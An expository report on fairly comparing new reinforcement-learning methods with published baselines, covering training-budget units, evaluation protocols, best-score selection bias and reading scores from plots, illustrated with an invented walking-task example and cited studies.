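# Comparing a new reinforcement-learning method with published baselines: training budgets, scores read from plots, and statistical significance

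## What a published baseline score is and three ways to use it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Readers and reviewers expect a paper that proposes a new method to compare it with existing ones, called baselines. Training every baseline afresh takes time and computing power, so authors often copy its score from an earlier paper and print it beside their own. The two scores may then come from training of different lengths, from different versions of the task, and from a handful of training runs each. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) documents that hundreds of papers had used a single collection of Atari games under many different evaluation rules. This often made direct comparison misleading, partly because evaluating the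 older methods again took a lot of computation.

### From a training run to a score

The agent is the program that learns, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. An environment step is one action and the environment's response to it. An episode is a sequence of steps that ends when the agent loses, reaches the goal or runs out of time. An episode's return is the sum of the rewards in it. In HalfCheetah, a standard test task, a simulated two-legged runner earns reward for moving forward, so a policy that runs faster has a higher return.

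*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments by Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, distinguishes an algorithm from the agents it produces. An agent is one individual produced by the algorithm, much as a laboratory rat is one individual of its subspecies. A run is one complete training of an algorithm from its own random start. Runs differ because the agent's neural network begins with random weights, and chance also affects the actions it tries and the situations it meets. Each run has its own seed, the number that starts the random generator, so "10 seeds" in a paper means 10 runs.

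*GzDRL* (2026), a library for training simulated robots, shows the effect of the seed on a hovering task. Five runs with the same seed gave identical learning curves (plots of score against the amount of training), while five runs that differed only in their seeds gave widely spread curves.

A published score also depends on the rules used to combine runs into one number. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, by Henderson, Islam and colleagues, reports a score of 2,201 ± 323 on HalfCheetah for PPO, a widely used algorithm. According to the caption, this is the average return over the last 100 episodes after 2 million steps, averaged again over five runs, and the ± is a standard error. Few published scores are described this fully, and without the description the 2,201 would be hard to use.

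Returns from different tasks do not share a scale, so papers that cover many tasks usually report normalised scores:

normalised score = (agent's score − random player's score) / (reference score − random player's score)

A normalised score of zero means no better than random play, and 1 (or 100%) means as good as the reference. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports that the method MeanQ-BBF averages 1,204.5 points on the Atari game Alien after 100,000 steps, compared with 184.8 for random play and 7,128.0 for a human player. Subtracting the random score from both the method's and the human's gives 1,019.7 / 6,943.2, or about 15%. On Amidar the method averages only 291.9 points, but random play gives 11.8 and the human 1,720.0, so its normalised score is slightly higher, at about 16%. The percentage also depends on the reference. The usual "human" for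 Atari is one games tester from a 2015 study, whereas *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses the world record, which gives a different percentage for the same play.

Most of the evidence about such scores comes from a few benchmarks. The Arcade Learning Environment lets an agent play around 60 Atari 2600 games through an emulator. MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and the name also refers to a family of tasks in which a simulated body, such as Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d, learns to move. The DeepMind Control Suite is another set of simulated control tasks, which many researchers use to train agents from images instead of the simulation's exact state. D4RL is a collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment during training. Minari, the successor to D4RL, is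 a newer library of such datasets.

### What a reported score depends on

The same algorithm can get very different scores depending on its network size and implementation. Henderson and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah with three sizes of policy network and kept the other settings fixed. It scored 2,201 with two layers of 64 units and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300. They also tested three existing implementations of an older algorithm, TRPO, on the same task with the same small network. These scored 1,939, 834 and 205, so a table entry labeled only "TRPO" could be any of the three.

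Much of this depends on tuning, the choice of settings before training starts. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recalls a well-known case. SimPLe's inventors reported that it beat an earlier method, Rainbow, when both had only 100,000 steps of Atari play to learn from. Another group then tuned Rainbow for this short training, and it performed significantly better. Patterson and colleagues show the same problem on Lunar Lander, a small landing task, where DQN, the classic Atari algorithm, performs poorly with settings that suited another task but improves greatly once tuned.

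A score also depends on the training budget, the amount of training that the method received. Atari papers have used anything from 100,000 to 50 million steps, and Castro cites evidence that the ranking of algorithms can be highly sensitive to the choice. Papers also count the budget in different units, which can mislead readers. The environment's settings matter too. In some Atari games the player has several lives, and a software library may or may not end the episode when one is lost. Castro found that this option can have a large effect on the score. Ending the episode when a life is lost is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium, but on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. Two researchers who both use their library's defaults may therefore be training on different tasks without knowing it.

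A published score also depends on the evaluation protocol, the rules that turn a run into one number. *ChainerRL* (2019), a software library whose developers tried to reproduce published Atari results, describes a convention of testing the agent repeatedly during training and reporting the highest average. Other papers may report the last average instead.

Chance also affects a published score. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two average curves looked like they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). A small set of runs can also miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs go badly wrong on Puddle World, a simple navigation task. The chance that ten runs contain no such failure is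 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%, so an honest experiment with ten runs will more often than not overstate how well DQN does there. Patterson and colleagues advise that five runs, a very common number in published tables, are almost always too few for a strong claim.

Anyone who wants to compare only the algorithms therefore has to hold all these other things equal or, where that is impractical, state what differs. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark for methods meant to withstand disturbances, reports that it trains methods built on the SAC algorithm for 1 million steps and those built on PPO for 2 million. The reason given is that PPO generally needs more interaction to reach a comparable stage of learning. A reader who cares about learning from few steps may reject that reasoning, but can see the imbalance and allow for it.

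### Copied, digitised and re-run scores

A copied score is a number taken from an earlier paper's table. Copying it takes a few minutes. The main risk is that the earlier paper's training budget, environment version, protocol or number of runs may not match the new experiment's.

Copying is nevertheless common and often disclosed. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026), which introduces an offline method, lists in an appendix the earlier papers its baseline numbers come from. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* has one copied column, for the 2022 method MeanQ, beside the results of its own five runs per game. Copying also limits a comparison to the scores others have published. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its method on 56 Atari games but compares it with the baselines on only 49, because only those games have a published score for every baseline. The headline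 result differs by 21 percentage points between the two sets.

A digitised score is a number estimated from an earlier paper's plot. Digitising a score takes somewhat more work than copying one from a table, but it requires no training and can supply a score at a training budget the table doesn't cover. The risks are that the curve is misread or that it measures something different from the table.

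Researchers have to read scores from plots because authors seldom release the data behind them, as *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) points out. Dorner (2021) based *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* on published learning curves. Dorner had to interpolate where plots were too coarse, and noticed that the Atari curves rarely reached the maximum score reported in the same papers. Software can misread plots too. *A low-cost LLM method to extract lifespan curves from published articles* (2026) tested a digitising program built for survival curves on 32 synthetic plots. Even with the axes supplied, the program returned nothing for nine plots and was grossly wrong, without warning, on another nine. Survival curves differ from learning curves, but crossing lines and black-and-white printing make both hard to read.

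A re-run score is a number that the new paper's authors get by training the baseline themselves. Of the three options, only this one lets them choose the budget, the protocol and the number of runs, but it takes the most resources. The main risk is that a bug or careless tuning makes the baseline perform worse than it did for its inventors, which makes the new method look better than it should.

The time needed to run a baseline depends on the task. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) reports that one run of IQL, a common offline baseline, takes about 43 minutes on one modern graphics processor. Five runs on each of 18 datasets would then take about 65 hours, which is feasible for most laboratories. By contrast, Dorner lists 9.5 days of training for the original DQN at 50 million Atari steps, though hardware has become much faster since.

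On the risk, Patterson and colleagues observe that researchers have usually spent months on their own algorithm and know far less about anyone else's. They recommend putting serious effort into the baselines, even if this gives the baselines a small advantage. Using the inventors' own code removes part of the problem. Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026), in *ReBRAC-v2*, did so for three recent offline methods, including the one from *Drift Q-Learning*, and evaluated all three under one protocol. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) also uses the baselines' official code, and rebuilds the exact environment version that belongs to each Minari dataset. Sometimes someone else has already run the baselines. Open RL Benchmark publishes more than 25,000 recorded runs, with the settings and software versions needed to repeat them.

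### An invented example

From here on, the report uses the following invented example. A team trained its new method on a simulated walking task for 1 million environment steps in each of ten runs. The average return is 5,200, with a standard deviation between runs of 600. The natural baseline is a method from an earlier paper. That paper's table lists the baseline at 5,800 ± 450 after 3 million steps, from five runs, with the ± left undefined. The paper also has a learning curve, which is at about 4,600 at 1 million steps, with a shaded band extending roughly 500 above and below it.

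| Score | Environment steps | Runs | Average return | Spread as given | New method minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 1 million | 10 | 5,200 | standard deviation 600 | – |
| Baseline, copied from the table | 3 million | 5 | 5,800 | ± 450, undefined | −600 |
| Baseline, digitised from the plot | 1 million | 5 | about 4,600 | band of about ± 500 | about +600 |

If the team takes the baseline score from the table, the new method looks worse by 600 points, about 10% of the baseline's score. If it reads the score from the plot, the new method looks better by 600 points, about 13%. The new method's score is the same in both comparisons. Provided that the plot and the table measure the same quantity, the results differ because the baseline gained about 1,200 points between 1 million and 3 million steps.

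The copied score is precise, but it comes from three times as much training as the comparison needs. Someone estimated the digitised score by eye from a plotted line, though it is for the right amount of training. The example has no re-run score because the team has not yet trained the baseline itself for 1 million steps.

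## Matching the training budget

The team in this invented example needs both training budgets in the same unit to compare the baseline's 3 million environment steps with the new method's 1 million. Papers count training in frames, environment steps, episodes, gradient updates or hours.

### Converting between units

An Atari console draws 60 frames a second. The agent normally chooses an action only once every four frames and repeats it in between, which is a frame skip of 4. Hence:

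environment steps = frames / frame skip

At four frames per step, the standard long experiment of 200 million frames is 50 million steps. The short benchmark, Atari 100k, counts steps, so its 100,000 steps are 400,000 frames. The long experiment is 500 times as long as the short one, but a reader who assumes both numbers are in the same unit will calculate 2,000.

Specialists also make mistakes when converting frames to actions or playing time. In a footnote to *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) warn that the units are confusing, but the same footnote equates 200 million frames with 500,000 actions, which is too low by a factor of 100. Castro puts 200 million frames at about 38 hours of play, but at 60 frames a second they last 926 hours, or about 39 days. The frame skip also needs checking,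 because the designers of the Arcade Learning Environment originally used 5, at which 200 million frames make only 40 million steps.

Simulated robots have the same complication, called "action repeat". In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the image-based version of their SAC-based robot-control algorithm for 1 million environment steps with an action repeat of 2. If those steps are the agent's decisions, the simulator advanced 2 million times. If they are simulator steps, the agent made only 500,000 decisions. Before copying a score from such an experiment, the team has to find out which kind of step the earlier paper reported.

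A number of episodes can be converted to a number of steps only when all episodes have the same length. Patterson and colleagues recommend fixing the number of steps rather than episodes because this gives every agent the same amount of experience. In a maze, a poor agent takes longer to reach the goal, so it gets more experience from 1,000 episodes than a good agent does. In a walking task that ends when the robot falls, a good agent gets more experience because it stays up longer.

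The number of gradient updates, the small corrections that training makes to the neural network, follows from the steps:

gradient updates = environment steps × update-to-data ratio

Rainbow, the Atari method from the previous section, makes one update every four steps, so it makes 12.5 million updates in 50 million steps. Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), its version for Atari 100k, makes one update per step, or roughly 100,000 in all. Rainbow therefore trains for 500 times as many steps as DER but makes only about 125 times as many updates.

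Steps and updates can even point in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues ran FlashSAC in two settings, one with a single simulated environment and one with 1,024 environments in parallel on a graphics processor:

| FlashSAC setting | One environment | 1,024 parallel environments |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 1 million | 50 million |
| Steps in each environment | 1 million | about 48,800 |
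| Updates per step | 1 | 2 per 1,024 |
| Gradient updates | 1 million | about 97,700 |
| Stored steps used in each update | 512 | 2,048 |
| Stored steps used in total | 512 million | 200 million |

The parallel setting has 50 times the experience but about a tenth of the updates, so neither setting simply has more training than the other. The table uses the ratio from the paper's main text. The paper's list of settings gives it as 2 per 2,048, which would halve the parallel setting's updates.

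When a method trains in parallel simulation, its budget is the total number of steps across all environments, because the agent learns from all of them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained their method, GoRL, for 180 million steps across 2,048 environments, or about 87,900 steps in each. The budget to compare is the 180 million. If a training log counts steps per environment, copying its figure would understate the budget by a factor of 2,048.

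Training time depends on the algorithm, the task and the machine. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, trained PPO and SAC on the DeepMind Control Suite with a simulator that runs on a graphics processor. On CheetahRun, PPO ran at 435,162 steps per second and SAC at 18,819. At those speeds, PPO's usual budget of 60 million steps takes about 2.3 minutes and SAC's usual 5 million takes about 4.4 minutes, so PPO gets 12 times the steps in roughly half the time. Zakka and colleagues plot the results against both steps and time, so readers can compare the algorithms either way.

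Training time depends on the hardware as well as the method. When Zakka and colleagues trained a robot hand to turn a cube, the same settings took about 2,080 seconds on one consumer graphics card and about 670 seconds on eight data-centre cards. Training times from an earlier paper are therefore of little use unless the new experiment runs on the same hardware. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by timing everything on one computer. They measured the simulator's time separately for each task, measured each algorithm's learning time on one representative task, and added the two. The totals are comparable with each other, but they are estimates rather than measurements of whole runs.

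### Budgets that match in one unit only

PPO discards its data after each round of learning, while methods built on SAC store theirs in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. PPO therefore tends to need more steps, and researchers often give it more, as with the 2-to-1 budgets in RobustRLlib. Kim and colleagues give PPO four times as many steps as FlashSAC. With a single environment, PPO gets 4 million steps, while FlashSAC and the other baselines get 1 million. With parallel environments, PPO gets 200 million and FlashSAC gets 50 million.

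PPO trained for 200 million steps, compared with 50 million for FlashSAC, and used about three times as much computing. Matching the computing would have stopped PPO at about 67 million steps. PPO's larger budget makes FlashSAC's lead on the hardest tasks, robot hands and humanoids, more convincing. On simpler tasks, such as four-legged walking, FlashSAC scores only slightly higher than PPO, but with a quarter of the steps.

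Beating a baseline that had a larger training budget is stronger evidence for the new method only if the extra training does not hurt the baseline, and sometimes it does. Zhang and colleagues compared GoRL with FPO, an earlier method that also generates actions with a flow model. On WalkerWalk, FPO's score fell sharply in the middle to late part of training and never recovered. It finished at 29, while plain PPO finished at 826. More training puts a baseline like this at a disadvantage, so the whole learning curve is more informative than the last point.

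Zhang and colleagues trained every method for 180 million steps. Averaged over three tasks, GoRL took 1.87 times as long as PPO and scored 1.63 times as high. In the time GoRL took, PPO could have run for about 337 million steps. The experiment therefore supports the claim that GoRL learns more from the same amount of experience, but it doesn't show how much of the lead would remain if both methods trained for the same number of hours.

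The reference score used for normalisation can also come from a longer training budget. Kim and colleagues normalise their MuJoCo results with the score that an older method, TD7, reached after 5 million steps, which is 18,165 on HalfCheetah. FlashSAC trains for only 1 million steps, so a normalised score of 1 means that it matched the score TD7 reached with five times as many steps. Anyone who copies the normalised score needs to know both step counts.

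### Equal budget or equal score

A fair comparison of methods with different budgets can either fix the budget and compare scores, or fix the score and compare budgets. In the invented example, the new method leads by about 600 points at 1 million steps, where it scores 5,200. The baseline's curve reaches 5,200 at 1.6 million steps, so the new method needs 37.5% fewer steps to reach that score.

The first comparison suits someone with a fixed amount of experience to spend, such as a laboratory with one robot and one week. The second suits someone who needs a certain level of skill and wants to know how much training that takes. Dorner made the second kind of comparison from published learning curves in a study of sample efficiency. Kim and colleagues also made it when they moved simulated walking policies to a real humanoid robot. On flat ground, the FlashSAC policy walked stably after about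 20 minutes of training, while PPO took about 3 hours to reach comparable performance. For climbing stairs, FlashSAC took about 4 hours and PPO nearly 20. The speed-up was therefore about ninefold on flat ground and fivefold on stairs, so no single figure covers both. The two methods also used different reward weights, so their returns would not have been comparable, and Kim and colleagues judged equal skill by how the robot behaved.

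The number of steps a new method saves depends on how steep the baseline's curve is at the chosen score. In the invented example, the baseline gains 600 points between 1 million and 1.6 million steps, then needs another 1.4 million steps to gain the next 600, so the same difference in score corresponds to more steps later in training.

When a learning curve is flat, the ratio of the steps two methods need to reach a similar score means almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues report that PPO scored 17.4 on HumanoidRun after 180 million steps, and that one version of GoRL had already scored 17.0 after 60 million. GoRL appears to need about a third of the steps only because PPO failed to improve. GoRL is designed to behave much like PPO in its first 60 million steps, and both scores are tiny beside the 326 that GoRL reached by the end.

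The equal-score comparison also needs both methods to reach the score. On HopperStand, the baselines of Zhang and colleagues levelled off below 300 on average, while GoRL passed 870. We therefore know only that the baselines would need more than 180 million steps to reach 870, if they ever did. Similarly, the invented team's method has never reached 5,800, so "1.6 times fewer steps" holds at a score of 5,200 but may not hold at higher scores.

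### When the published budget is longer or shorter

If the published budget is larger than the new method's, as in the example, the team can match them in three ways. It can read the baseline's score at 1 million steps from the learning curve, which requires no new training but introduces plot-reading errors. It can retrain the baseline for 1 million steps. Or it can train the new method for the published 3 million steps and compare the result with the 5,800 in the table.

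The third way is to train the new method for longer, which needs no plot and no baseline code, though authors tend to overlook it. Ten new runs of 3 million steps come to 30 million steps, three times the original experiment. If the team saved the complete state of each run, including the replay buffer, it could instead continue the old runs for another 2 million steps each, or 20 million in total. Longer training also shows whether the new method keeps its lead or learns quickly and then stops at a lower level, which the short comparison cannot show. Castro describes a similar check for BBF, a method for Atari 100k, whose inventors also ran it well past 100,000 steps to make sure that it could continue to improve.

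If the team can't do any of this, it can still report the score of 5,800 with "3 million steps" beside it and draw no conclusion about which method is better at 1 million steps. If the new method scores higher than the baseline with less training, that is a strong result, subject to the warning about baselines that get worse with more training. If it scores lower with less training, the comparison shows very little.

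If the published budget is shorter, matching it usually takes less compute. If the earlier paper had stopped at 500,000 steps, the team could use its own method's score at that point, since it has the full data for its own learning curves. It should not guess how the baseline's curve would continue to 1 million steps, because the first half of a curve doesn't determine where it will level off. Comparing the new method at 1 million steps with the baseline at 500,000 would give the new method twice the training, making a win hard to interpret.

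### Why a mid-run score can differ from a short run's score

Using a long run's score at 1 million steps assumes that a run of only 1 million steps would have reached the same score. This is true if nothing in the program depends on the planned length, because the two runs are then the same up to that point. But many programs use schedules that change a setting gradually over the planned length.

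The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is a common example. FlashSAC lowers it from 0.0003 to 0.00015 along a cosine curve. Suppose a program stretches this curve over the whole run:

learning rate at step t = 0.00015 + 0.000075 × (1 + cos(π × t / T)), where T is the total number of steps

At 1 million steps, the learning rate is 0.0002625 in a 3-million-step run but has fallen to 0.00015 in a 1-million-step run. The longer run's updates are therefore still large when those of the shorter run have shrunk, and large updates late in training tend to make a policy less steady.

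Exploration schedules can have a much stronger effect. Atari agents usually take a random action with probability ε, which decreases linearly from 1 to a small value such as 0.01. Suppose the decrease lasts for the first tenth of the run. In a run of 50 million steps, it takes 5 million steps, so after 100,000 steps ε is still 0.98 and the agent plays almost at random. In a run of 100,000 steps, it takes only 10,000. The long run's score at 100,000 steps would therefore be close to a random player's, and could not be used to judge how well the same algorithm does with a 100,000-step budget.

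GoRL trains in four stages of 60, 60, 30 and 30 million steps, and the component that generates its more complex actions starts to change only after the first stage. On HumanoidStand, one version averaged 90 at the end of the first stage, 874 after the second and 976 at the end of training. A run planned for 60 million steps would fit all four stages into that budget, so its final score could be very different from the 90 that this longer run had reached at 60 million steps.

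When a baseline's settings follow a schedule planned for a longer run, its mid-run score usually understates what it could do with the shorter budget, which favours the new method. In the invented example, the score of 4,600 at 1 million steps is a fair estimate only if the earlier paper used constant settings, which the team can often check in that paper's list of settings or its code. If the settings followed a schedule over 3 million steps, the 600-point lead is probably too large, and the team can find out by how much only by running the baseline with a schedule planned for 1 million steps.

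Constant settings do not remove the problem entirely, because the earlier authors chose them for 3 million steps and other values might have been better for 1 million. Tuning can affect scores enough to reverse a ranking.

### Rankings that change with the length of training

Atari research has no single standard length. Castro lists the lengths that researchers have used, some in frames and some in steps. In common units they are:

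| Length as usually quoted | Environment steps | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | 0.1 million | 1.9 hours |
| 4 million frames | 1 million | 18.5 hours |
| 40 million frames | 10 million | 7.7 days |
| 100 million frames | 25 million | 19 days |
| 200 million frames | 50 million | 39 days |

Castro suspects that the amount of computation required, along with some arbitrariness, explains most of these choices, and argues that the scientific question should determine them. Computation is certainly a factor. A run of 100,000 steps took 2 to 4 hours on the graphics processor that Obando-Ceron and colleagues used, and one of 40 million frames took 1 to 2 days.

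Obando-Ceron and colleagues measured how much the training budget matters. They varied settings such as network width and update frequency in DER and DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN for the short benchmark. They trained each variant five times on each of 26 Atari games, both for 100,000 steps and for 40 million frames, which is 100 times as long. The study included about 108,000 runs. For each setting, they ranked the values by score at each training length and checked whether the order was the same.

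Their THC score measures disagreement. For each value of a setting, it divides the difference between the value's highest and lowest ranks by the largest possible difference, then averages the results over all values. If three values keep their order, the score is 0. If the order reverses completely, the ranks move by 2, 0 and 2 places, and the score is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. Values whose confidence intervals overlap share an averaged rank, which keeps small random differences from counting as reversals.

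The best values at 100,000 steps mostly did not remain the best at the longer length. Several reversed:

| Setting | At 100,000 steps | At 10 million steps (40 million frames) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's ε, a small constant in the optimiser | best below 0.00015 | best at 0.015 |
| Width of the image-processing layers | a quarter of the standard width is worst | a quarter of the standard width is best |
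| Layer normalisation in the later layers | worse than no normalisation | better than the alternatives |
| Update horizon, the number of future rewards in each learning target | best at about 10 | best at low values, down to 1 for DER |
| Steps between updates | best at 1 | longer gaps do better |

Castro cites this study as evidence that the ranking of algorithms depends on training length. The study ranked values of settings within two algorithms, but the difference is small, because a paper might present a change such as adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, as a new method. On this evidence, "DER with layer normalisation" would lose to plain DER on the short benchmark and beat it on the long one. The re-tuning of Rainbow for Atari 100k, which put it ahead of SimPLe, also suggests that rankings depend on training length.

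Because long runs take a lot of compute, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tried more values at the short length and picked by hand which ones to repeat at the long length. The best long-run value is therefore the best of a smaller set. This limitation affects exactly where the best value lies more than the reversals, which involve values they tried at both lengths.

The invented team should therefore include the training length in its claim. Its data could support "better than the baseline after 1 million steps", but not the wider claim "better than the baseline", because the team has not run its own method for 3 million steps.

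### Training that the count leaves out

Two methods can report the same number of steps even though one used substantial extra training that its count omits. GoRL is a small, well-documented example. At the end of each of its first three stages, Zhang and colleagues collected new data to train the action generator, using 8 rounds with 64 environments and 1,000 steps each, or 512,000 steps. The three sets add about 1.5 million steps, less than 1% of the 180 million against which they report their results. They disclose the extra steps, which is reasonable for an amount that small.

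Pre-training can make up a large share of a policy's training steps. Zakka and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to follow joystick commands in three phases: 100 million steps on the basic task, 50 million with a wider range of turning commands, and 100 million on rough ground. Counting only the last phase would give 100 million steps for a policy that needed 250 million. The same problem arises when a method starts from a network that somebody else trained. Zhang and colleagues describe DSRL, which keeps a pre-trained action generator fixed and learns only how to steer it. DSRL's online steps cover learning to steer but not the generator's earlier training, while a method that starts from scratch has to learn both with its own steps. A comparison between the two should either add the earlier training to the count or say that the methods start from different points.

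It is better to report demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or another program doing the task well, separately from the agent's own training steps. A hundred demonstrations of 1,000 steps each add only 100,000 steps to the total, but they show the agent successful behaviour that it might have needed millions of steps to discover, so the total understates their value. If a trained policy produced the demonstrations, its training is part of the budget too.

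In many papers, the largest omission from the reported training budget is tuning, since each trial of a setting is a full training run. On the Atari game Gopher, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that changing DER's update horizon from 10 to 1 raised the score about 28-fold at 40 million frames (10 million steps). Trying all seven horizons they list, with five runs each, would take 35 runs, or 350 million steps, but the reported budget would be only 10 million. A method tuned this way can therefore have a large advantage over an untuned baseline with the same reported budget.

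In *FlashSAC*, the visible imbalance again favours the baselines. Kim and colleagues used one configuration for all tasks, with small adjustments for each benchmark, while the baselines in the parallel setting were tuned for each task. But Kim and colleagues also compared many values of FlashSAC's settings on four of the benchmark's tasks, and the reported 50 million steps do not include those runs. In its own paper, the invented team should state how many configurations it tried for the new method, how many runs it used, how long they were, and which tasks they covered. It should give the same figures for the baseline where the earlier paper reports them.

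## Checking that two scores were measured the same way

Two papers can report different scores for the same algorithm trained for the same number of steps. Each paper has its own rules for calculating a score from a run and may use a different version of the task. The hypothetical team has to check both before copying the baseline's score.

### The rules that produce the number

Training usually pauses at fixed intervals to test the current policy for several episodes, so each run produces a series of test scores. Authors may report the last score, the average of the last few, or the highest. Some go further and report the best of several runs.

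Offline reinforcement learning papers calculate their scores in widely different ways. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) describes its protocol fully. It averages the last ten tests of each run, with ten episodes per test, and the policy always takes its mean action instead of drawing one at random. *Design from Policies* (2023) averages the last six saved policies from each of five runs, with ten episodes per policy, for a total of 300 episodes. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the dataset library, instead reports the score of the best saved policy, averaged over three runs.

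Other authors average the returns of the training episodes instead of running separate tests. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends this, and its own benchmark uses the last 100 training episodes. To score well, the agent has to perform well while it is still exploring. With a separate test, an agent could play badly throughout training to gather information and still get a high score.

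Scores also depend on how often the agent acts at random during tests. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that the code for DrQ, an Atari method, chose a random action 5% of the time during tests, instead of the usual 0.1%. An Atari agent makes about 15 decisions a second, so it acts at random about every 1.3 seconds at 5% and about once a minute at 0.1%. A lower rate does not always raise scores, though. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that Atari policies with some random actions tend to outscore policies with none.

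### Why the best of several tests is too high

Suppose that one run on the invented walking task has stopped improving, and that the policy's true average return stays at exactly 5,200. Single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 1,000, so the average of a 25-episode test has a standard error of 1,000 / √25 = 200. Ten tests might give:

5,130, 5,410, 4,960, 5,250, 5,020, 5,540, 5,180, 5,330, 4,890, 5,290

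The average is 5,200 and the last value is 5,290, but the highest is 5,540. The policy was equally good in all ten tests, so the extra 340 points are luck. If the test errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be:

| Tests during training | 25 episodes per test | 100 episodes per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| 10 | 5,508 | 5,354 |
| 50 | 5,650 | 5,425 |
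| 200 | 5,749 | 5,475 |

When a paper reports the highest test score from each run, testing more often raises the score even though the policy is no better. Longer tests reduce the error but do not remove it. Averaging over more runs does not reduce it, because each run's highest score is too high on average. If the invented baseline's 5,800 were the best of 50 such 25-episode tests on a policy that had levelled off, about 450 points of it would be luck, which is most of its 600-point lead over the new method.

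Taking the maximum also hides instability. In the Atari game Centipede, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* compares DQN with a method that uses hand-designed image features. The feature-based method reached a high score early and then collapsed, while DQN's scores were more stable but peaked much lower. A table of best scores would show only the feature-based method's advantage.

Testing the chosen policy again on fresh episodes and reporting the second result removes the luck. In the example, the policy that scored 5,540 would average 5,200 in the second test. That score still describes the best moment of training and doesn't show how the run ended.

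There is a reasonable case for reporting the best policy's score. Younis and colleagues note that some offline methods can diverge late in training, so the last policy's score understates what the method reached. They also warn that their own scores are optimistic and comparable only with other best-policy scores. But finding the best policy requires trying the candidates in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. *Design from Policies* treats trying out the last six policies as a form of online fine-tuning.

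Papers disagree about which protocols are standard, so the word alone doesn't show that two scores were measured the same way. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) tests its Atari agent for 100 episodes every million frames, or 200 times in a full run. Its summary score of 7.4, where 1 is human level, uses the best single test for each game, "as is standard". Agarwal and colleagues call protocols that take a maximum non-standard.

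### How the protocol reversed an Atari ranking

Agarwal and colleagues examined CURL, a method for Atari 100k whose published median score was higher than that of its baseline, DER. CURL's score was the highest of ten tests during training, whereas DER's was not.

They trained DER 100 times on each of the benchmark's 26 games and scored the runs both ways. Under CURL's rule, DER scored far above CURL's published score. The rule made a bigger difference than the choice of method, and when both methods were scored under the same rule, the evidence strongly favoured DER. CURL's published score came from 20 runs, more than most papers on this benchmark used, so the problem was not a shortage of runs.

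DER's original code was not public, so Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own version and changed one setting, the update horizon, from 20 to 10. Their DER may therefore perform somewhat better or worse than the original. This does not affect their comparison of the two scoring rules, because they applied both rules to the same algorithm.

They found a different maximum in SUNRISE, another method that used DER as its baseline. SUNRISE's score for each game was the best result among eight configurations, each run three times. To measure the effect of this selection, they applied it to DER with eight values of a dummy setting that changed nothing. The results differed only by chance, yet picking the best one reproduced much of SUNRISE's published improvement over DER. The selection also uses 24 runs per game, or 2.4 million steps of experience, on a benchmark that allows 100,000.

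Some researchers defend reporting the best of several runs because a user could also train several times and keep the best policy. Agarwal and colleagues reply that "train N times and keep the best" is a different algorithm. A set of N runs gives only one result for that algorithm, so measuring it properly takes several sets. Its training budget is also N times as large.

### Printing both scores

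Alles, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlowQ*, report their offline method under two rules. They tested each policy every 20,000 gradient updates for 20 episodes, in five runs per dataset. The main table averages the last ten tests, and an appendix gives the best result during training:

| Tasks | Average of last ten tests | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 85.6 | 90.2 |
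| AntMaze navigation (6 datasets) | 69.3 | 93.3 |
| Pen manipulation (2 datasets) | 77.8 | 132.9 |

The gap is about 5 points on locomotion and 55 on pen manipulation, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

Chance explains part of the gap between best and final scores. An AntMaze score is the percentage of episodes in which the simulated robot reaches its goal. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time has a 3.5% chance of succeeding in at least 18 of 20 episodes. Over 50 independent tests of 20 episodes, it has an 84% chance of scoring 90% or more at least once. But chance cannot explain the whole gap on one dataset, where FlowQ averaged 65.2 at the end of training and 100.0 at its best. A policy that stayed at 65% would be very unlikely to succeed in all 20 episodes in any of 50 tests, so the policies must have been much better at some point in training than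 at the end.

Alles and colleagues prefer to report the average score at the end of training because a single best result is not a robust indicator. But the published scores for QIPO, an earlier method, were the best reached during training, so they needed FlowQ's best scores to compare the two. Measured this way, FlowQ scored higher on both AntMaze (93.3 to QIPO's 72.0) and locomotion (90.2 to 86.3). FlowQ's end-of-training averages were 69.3 and 85.6, so comparing those with QIPO's best scores would make QIPO look better on both.

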